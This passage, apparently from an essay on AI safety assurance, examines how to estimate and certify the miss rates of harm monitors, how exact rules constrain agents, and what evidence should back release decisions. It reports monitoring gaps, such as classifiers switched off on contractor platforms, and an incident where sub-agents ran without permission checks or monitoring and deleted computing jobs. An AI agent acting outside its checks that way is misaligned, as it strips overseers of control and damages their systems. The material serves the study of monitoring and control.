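Anthropic had to correct a published assessment for a similar reason. Its first risk report, in February 2026, did not account for the contractor platforms, where the classifiers for biological weapons were switched off at the time. As The Next Web reported, Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. An easy precaution is to send a known harmful test message through every route each day and confirm that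 a flag arrives, much as the steering system tests its relay at every start-up.

Other evidence would only mean that the claim no longer applies. A new version of the monitor, a new threshold or a revised harm policy would each require a new estimate. So would a new chatbot model, because the monitor also reads its replies. A large group of new users writing in another language could change the mix of harms. A jailbreak posted online would make the red-team result obsolete the same day, but the estimate for July to September would still be correct.

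### Exact rules where an agent's actions allow them

A company can recover some of the missing premises for agents, because some harmful actions cross a measurable limit. Suppose an agent buys supplies and edits code for a small firm. The payment service can refuse any purchase that takes the day's total above $500. The network can block connections to unlisted addresses, and the operating system can block changes to files outside the project folder. A learned monitor then checks whatever these rules allow.

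| Rule | Harm it stops | Harm it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $500 a day | Emptying the firm's account | A $400 payment to a fraudster |
| Connect only to listed addresses | Sending files to an unknown server | Posting a secret on a listed site |
| Change files only in the project folder | Deleting the firm's accounts | Adding a security hole to the project's code |

A spending limit doesn't require a list of the reasons an agent might overspend. It applies equally to a mistake, a misunderstanding and a malicious instruction, and a persuasive message cannot change it. The code that enforces it is short enough to verify, so it could be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. The limit still has to be defined carefully, since a limit of $500 per purchase would allow ten purchases of $499.

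Suppose that agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions and that 600 of them would break one of the rules. The monitor alone misses 50 of those 600 and 120 of the other 400, or 17% overall. With the rules in place, the system misses only the 120, or 12%. The monitor now judges only the other 400 actions, which are harder cases, and it misses 30% of them. A company that published only the monitor's miss rate would seem to have become less safe, so it should also publish the rate for the whole system.

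Even if the monitor caught nothing, this system would miss at most 40% of the harm, provided the rules worked and the mix of harms stayed the same. But attackers would change the mix, because someone who finds network access blocked will look for harm that doesn't need it.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend architectures of this kind because they reduce how much people need to trust any one learned component. They also say that designers should not assume failures are independent, and should use experimental data on how failures correlate where possible. One setting can disable both layers. In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, an employee's agent started sub-agents that had their permission checks switched off and were outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs.

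Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes to both layers. The company has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Exact rules also block some legitimate actions, such as a $600 purchase that the firm needs. They do little to prevent harm from a chat service, because limits on spending, connections or files can't separate instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm or a convincing fraudulent letter from harmless text.

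### Certification by sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems in two stages, modeled on aviation. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then tests the system on randomly altered inputs within that range and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if this limit is no higher than $\delta$. Neither stage requires access to the system's internals.

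Their example is a camera system that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brakes. They take a $\delta$ of one in a billion from aviation and ask for 99% confidence. They calculate the limit with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. If $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, and the system never fails in testing, the inequality requires

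$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

samples. For their example, that is about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. The exact binomial limit needs far fewer:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 99% confidence | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Samples by the exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 44 |
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| One in a billion | 2.3 billion billion | 4.6 billion |

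Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough. The choice of bound would matter for a harm monitor because each sample would have to be a harmful conversation. Reviewers at the imaginary service would have to read about 230 million random conversations to find 23,026 harmful ones, and about 4.6 million to find 459. Aviation's one in a billion is also a rate per hour, while the test measures a rate per image, so the two can't be compared directly.

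The method has other limits for text. For each input, it fits a bell curve to the system's scores on altered copies and uses the curve to calculate the chance of an error. When researchers added typing errors to text for language models, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after a correction. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but there is no formal guarantee when the scores don't follow a bell curve. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks, and they consider a certificate invalid if real conditions change significantly.

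For a harm monitor, such a certificate could show that the monitor still catches a known harmful request when the user misspells it, but not how much harm the monitor misses. The first stage is probably the more useful part of the proposal, because someone other than the developer chooses the acceptable miss rate, in public and before the test.

### Updating a claim from operating data

Two methods from researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems update safety evidence while a system is running. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day, because one overall rate can hide large differences between situations. For example, a camera is more likely to miss a pedestrian in heavy rain than in clear weather. The method then weights the estimates by how often each combination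 occurs. If the system estimates a 70% probability that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of a failure in dry weather.

A harm monitor's miss rate could be calculated separately for each language. Suppose the monitor misses 18 of 360 harmful English conversations and 22 of 40 harmful Spanish ones. Its overall miss rate is 10%, but the rate is 5% in English and 55% in Spanish. If the Spanish share of harmful conversations rose from 10% to 30%, the overall rate would double to 20% without any change in the monitor.

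Separate estimates need a lot of data. Five languages, 90 kinds of harm and three conversation lengths make 1,350 combinations. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% in each with 95% confidence would take at least 299 harmful examples per combination, or about 400,000 in total. Herd and colleagues' method does give each estimate an explicit uncertainty, so an evaluator can see which combinations have almost no evidence.

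*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust confidence in a particular claim. Its example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing, a recall of 95.66%. While the car drives, software records a violation whenever the detector misses more than a set share of the nearby cones. Confidence in the claim rises slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately when one occurs.

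They chose this rule over a standard Bayesian update, which would change very little after a single failure. One more missed cone would lower the estimated recall from 95.62% to 95.58%. Their rule responds faster, but its result is no longer an ordinary probability, so an evaluator could not put it into a bound like the 16% above.

Their demonstration runs in a simulator that records every cone, but a chat service has no such record of harm. If reviewers at the imaginary service read 5,000 random passed conversations a day, they will find no misses on 95% of days. If the number of misses doubled, they would still find none on 90% of days. A rule that raised confidence after every day with no misses found would therefore raise it on most days even if the monitor was getting worse. The evaluator would need about 900,000 labels, or six months of reading at that pace, to have an 80% chance of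 noticing the doubling with a 5% risk of a false alert.

Evidence against a claim can arrive much faster. Anthropic's self-assessment method can check every conversation with little extra compute, because the model has just processed the text and needs only a short instruction and a few words of output. Zhang and colleagues report that it has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If a method like this finds a large group of conversations that another monitor did not flag, and people confirm they are harmful, the finding can disprove a claim within days. If it finds none, both monitors may be missing the same harms.

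### What a release decision rests on

In late November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models because of its monitors. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Eadicicco (2026) reported it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay as saying that the pause will last until Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers, which "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

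The passage does not specify what miss rate, false alarm rate or amount of red-teaming would meet the standard. Anthropic may use a number internally, but outsiders cannot tell from the announcement how far short the classifiers fell or what result would end the pause.

Johnson's article also merges the pause with a separate decision. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, explains that the six-week delay applies to training a new model. Amodei said no specific incident prompted that delay.

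Anthropic has expressed such standards in words before. In 2025, its policy required safeguards that would "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons, and set seven criteria for showing that they did. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that various catastrophic harms are "likely to be mitigated". One of the report's main claims is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which puts into words the premise that the list of failure modes is closed.

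A verbal argument can still be a reasonable basis for a decision if outsiders can examine the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, drew on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with such access could, for instance, relabel a sample of passed traffic themselves.

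A number would be needed even more if the law required a pause. Amodei proposes that governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Someone would then have to decide how much safety and security must improve for a given gain in capability. One simple approach is to hold expected harm constant. If each missed conversation with a new model could do three times as much damage, the acceptable miss rate would fall from 10% to about 3.3%.

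Confirming that the monitor met the new limit would be harder than finding that it didn't. A single universal jailbreak, or a few dozen confirmed misses, could justify withholding a model. But if the imaginary service improved its monitor until the true miss rate was 2%, reviewers would have to read roughly 8 million passed conversations to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3.3%. That is twice as many as they needed for the earlier claim.

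Before release, a new model has no public traffic to sample. The company could run the new monitor on conversations with the old model, but people may ask a more capable model for different things. A limited release would supply real traffic. At 100,000 conversations a day and the same base rate, a month of traffic would contain about 300 harmful conversations. If the monitor missed 2% of them, reviewers would have to read nearly all of the month's 3 million conversations to find the roughly six misses.
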